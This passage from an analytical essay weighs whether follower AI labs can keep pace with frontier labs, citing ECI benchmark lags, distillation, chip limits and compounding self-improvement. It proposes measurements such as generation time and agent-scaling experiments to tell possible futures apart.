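The main reason for optimism is that followers have already kept up through one large acceleration, when the frontier's rate of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in 2024. If the followers had continued at the old rate, their lag would have grown by about a year by November 2026. Instead they adopted reasoning models within months. What speeds up the leaders seems to reach the followers soon afterwards, and a follower that copies benefits more when the gap is larger.

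That record covers a period when people did most of the research. When agents do it, a company can turn more chips directly into more researchers, so a given shortage of chips may set a follower back further than it used to. Trammell's limit on parallel work weakens this objection, but he also expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together once they are AIs. The companies with the most chips would presumably gain most from that jump. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and past lags don't help because neither effect has operated at full strength.

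A stronger reason for doubt is that the lag may have stayed short because leaders sold access to their models. In Gan's model, the lag is five months if leaders sell access and more than 18 if they don't. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that investors could support a leading project for about five years without it having to sell its innovations, but he later listed lost revenue among the factors that shorten leads, since rivals that do sell can outgrow a project that doesn't. So far commercial pressure seems to have prevailed, since even Claude Mythos Preview had a public counterpart within months. But one case from a year of intense competition is weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that could replace its own researchers.

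Even a constant lag may not be reassuring. Kokotajlo estimated that a 30-year lead would have let one power take over the world during or after the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. A five-month lead, or 0.4 years, is just inside that range. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that AI that improves itself would widen the capability gap to a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

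Kokotajlo argued by analogy to the history of warships and aircraft, and he was not very confident in the argument. When a reader of his review asked whether the advantage depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, he answered "Maybe". If it depends on the lead in ideas, a steady lag becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. But if software has a ceiling, as Davidson and Houlden assume, then in the constant-lag model a follower with enough resources reaches it five months after the leader, and the gap closes. The danger would then come from what the leader could do during those months.

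On balance, the record is good evidence that followers can keep up with leaders who sell their best models, but poor evidence about leaders who keep those models to themselves. It gives almost no evidence about whether progress compounds.

### Measurements that would tell the possibilities apart

The lag alone cannot separate an equal follower from one that lives on copying, so other measurements have to do it. Four possibilities would look like this:

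| Possibility | Lag | Gap in capability | Follower's time over a stretch, compared with the leader's | Lag if copying became impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, equal and independent follower | constant | constant | equal | constant |
| Compounding, equal and independent follower | constant | grows | equal | constant |
| Compounding, leader has a lasting advantage | grows steadily | grows | longer | grows steadily or faster |
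| Compounding, follower relies on copying | constant or shrinking | grows | equal or shorter | grows quickly |

The most direct test of a lasting advantage is to compare how long leaders and followers take to make the same gain in capability, and anyone can do this with public scores. On the ECI, closed models went from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro in 216 days. Open-weight models covered roughly the same range, from Qwen3-235B to Kimi K2.6, in 269 days, which is 25% longer. But DeepSeek-V3.2 came out four months after Qwen3-235B and scored within a point of it. Starting from DeepSeek-V3.2, the followers took 140 days, 35% less than the leaders. The test needs several years of releases before its results can show much.

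Measuring how much AI helps inside the companies would be faster than waiting for releases. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would need from the leading laboratories: the growth in training efficiency, the share of technical advances made by AI, and the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI as a researcher. No public data exist on that split. The same figures from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu would show whether AI helps a follower as much as it helped the leader at the same level. Equal help would support the constant-lag model, and less help would predict a growing lag years before releases could show it.

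Forethought proposes that frontier laboratories report their generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one improved system to the next. A follower whose generation time was longer than the leader's had been at the same capability level would fall behind even with equally good ideas. Even with these measurements, no finite stretch of data could confirm or rule out explosive growth without strong assumptions, because Forethought shows that such growth depends on how speed rises with capability over the whole path ahead. Measuring a lasting advantage over a follower is easier, because it only requires comparing the two over levels that both have already passed.

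Experiments could show how much a leader gains from extra chips. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would indicate how much a company gains from having three times as many. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to research projects to test how much a shortage of chips slows progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from early data when self-improvement levels off.

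If the better safeguards of late 2026 make distillation much harder and the lag of Chinese models then jumps, that would suggest these models had depended on distillation. But the new chip rule took effect at about the same time and would also lengthen their lag. American open-weight developers such as Amazon can provide a comparison, because the rule does not limit their chips. If the Chinese lag grows while the American open-weight lag stays the same, the chips are a likely cause, though Chinese companies may also have relied more on distillation than American ones. If both lags grow together, the cause is more likely to be something that affects every follower, such as leaders sharing less or getting more out of their own AI.
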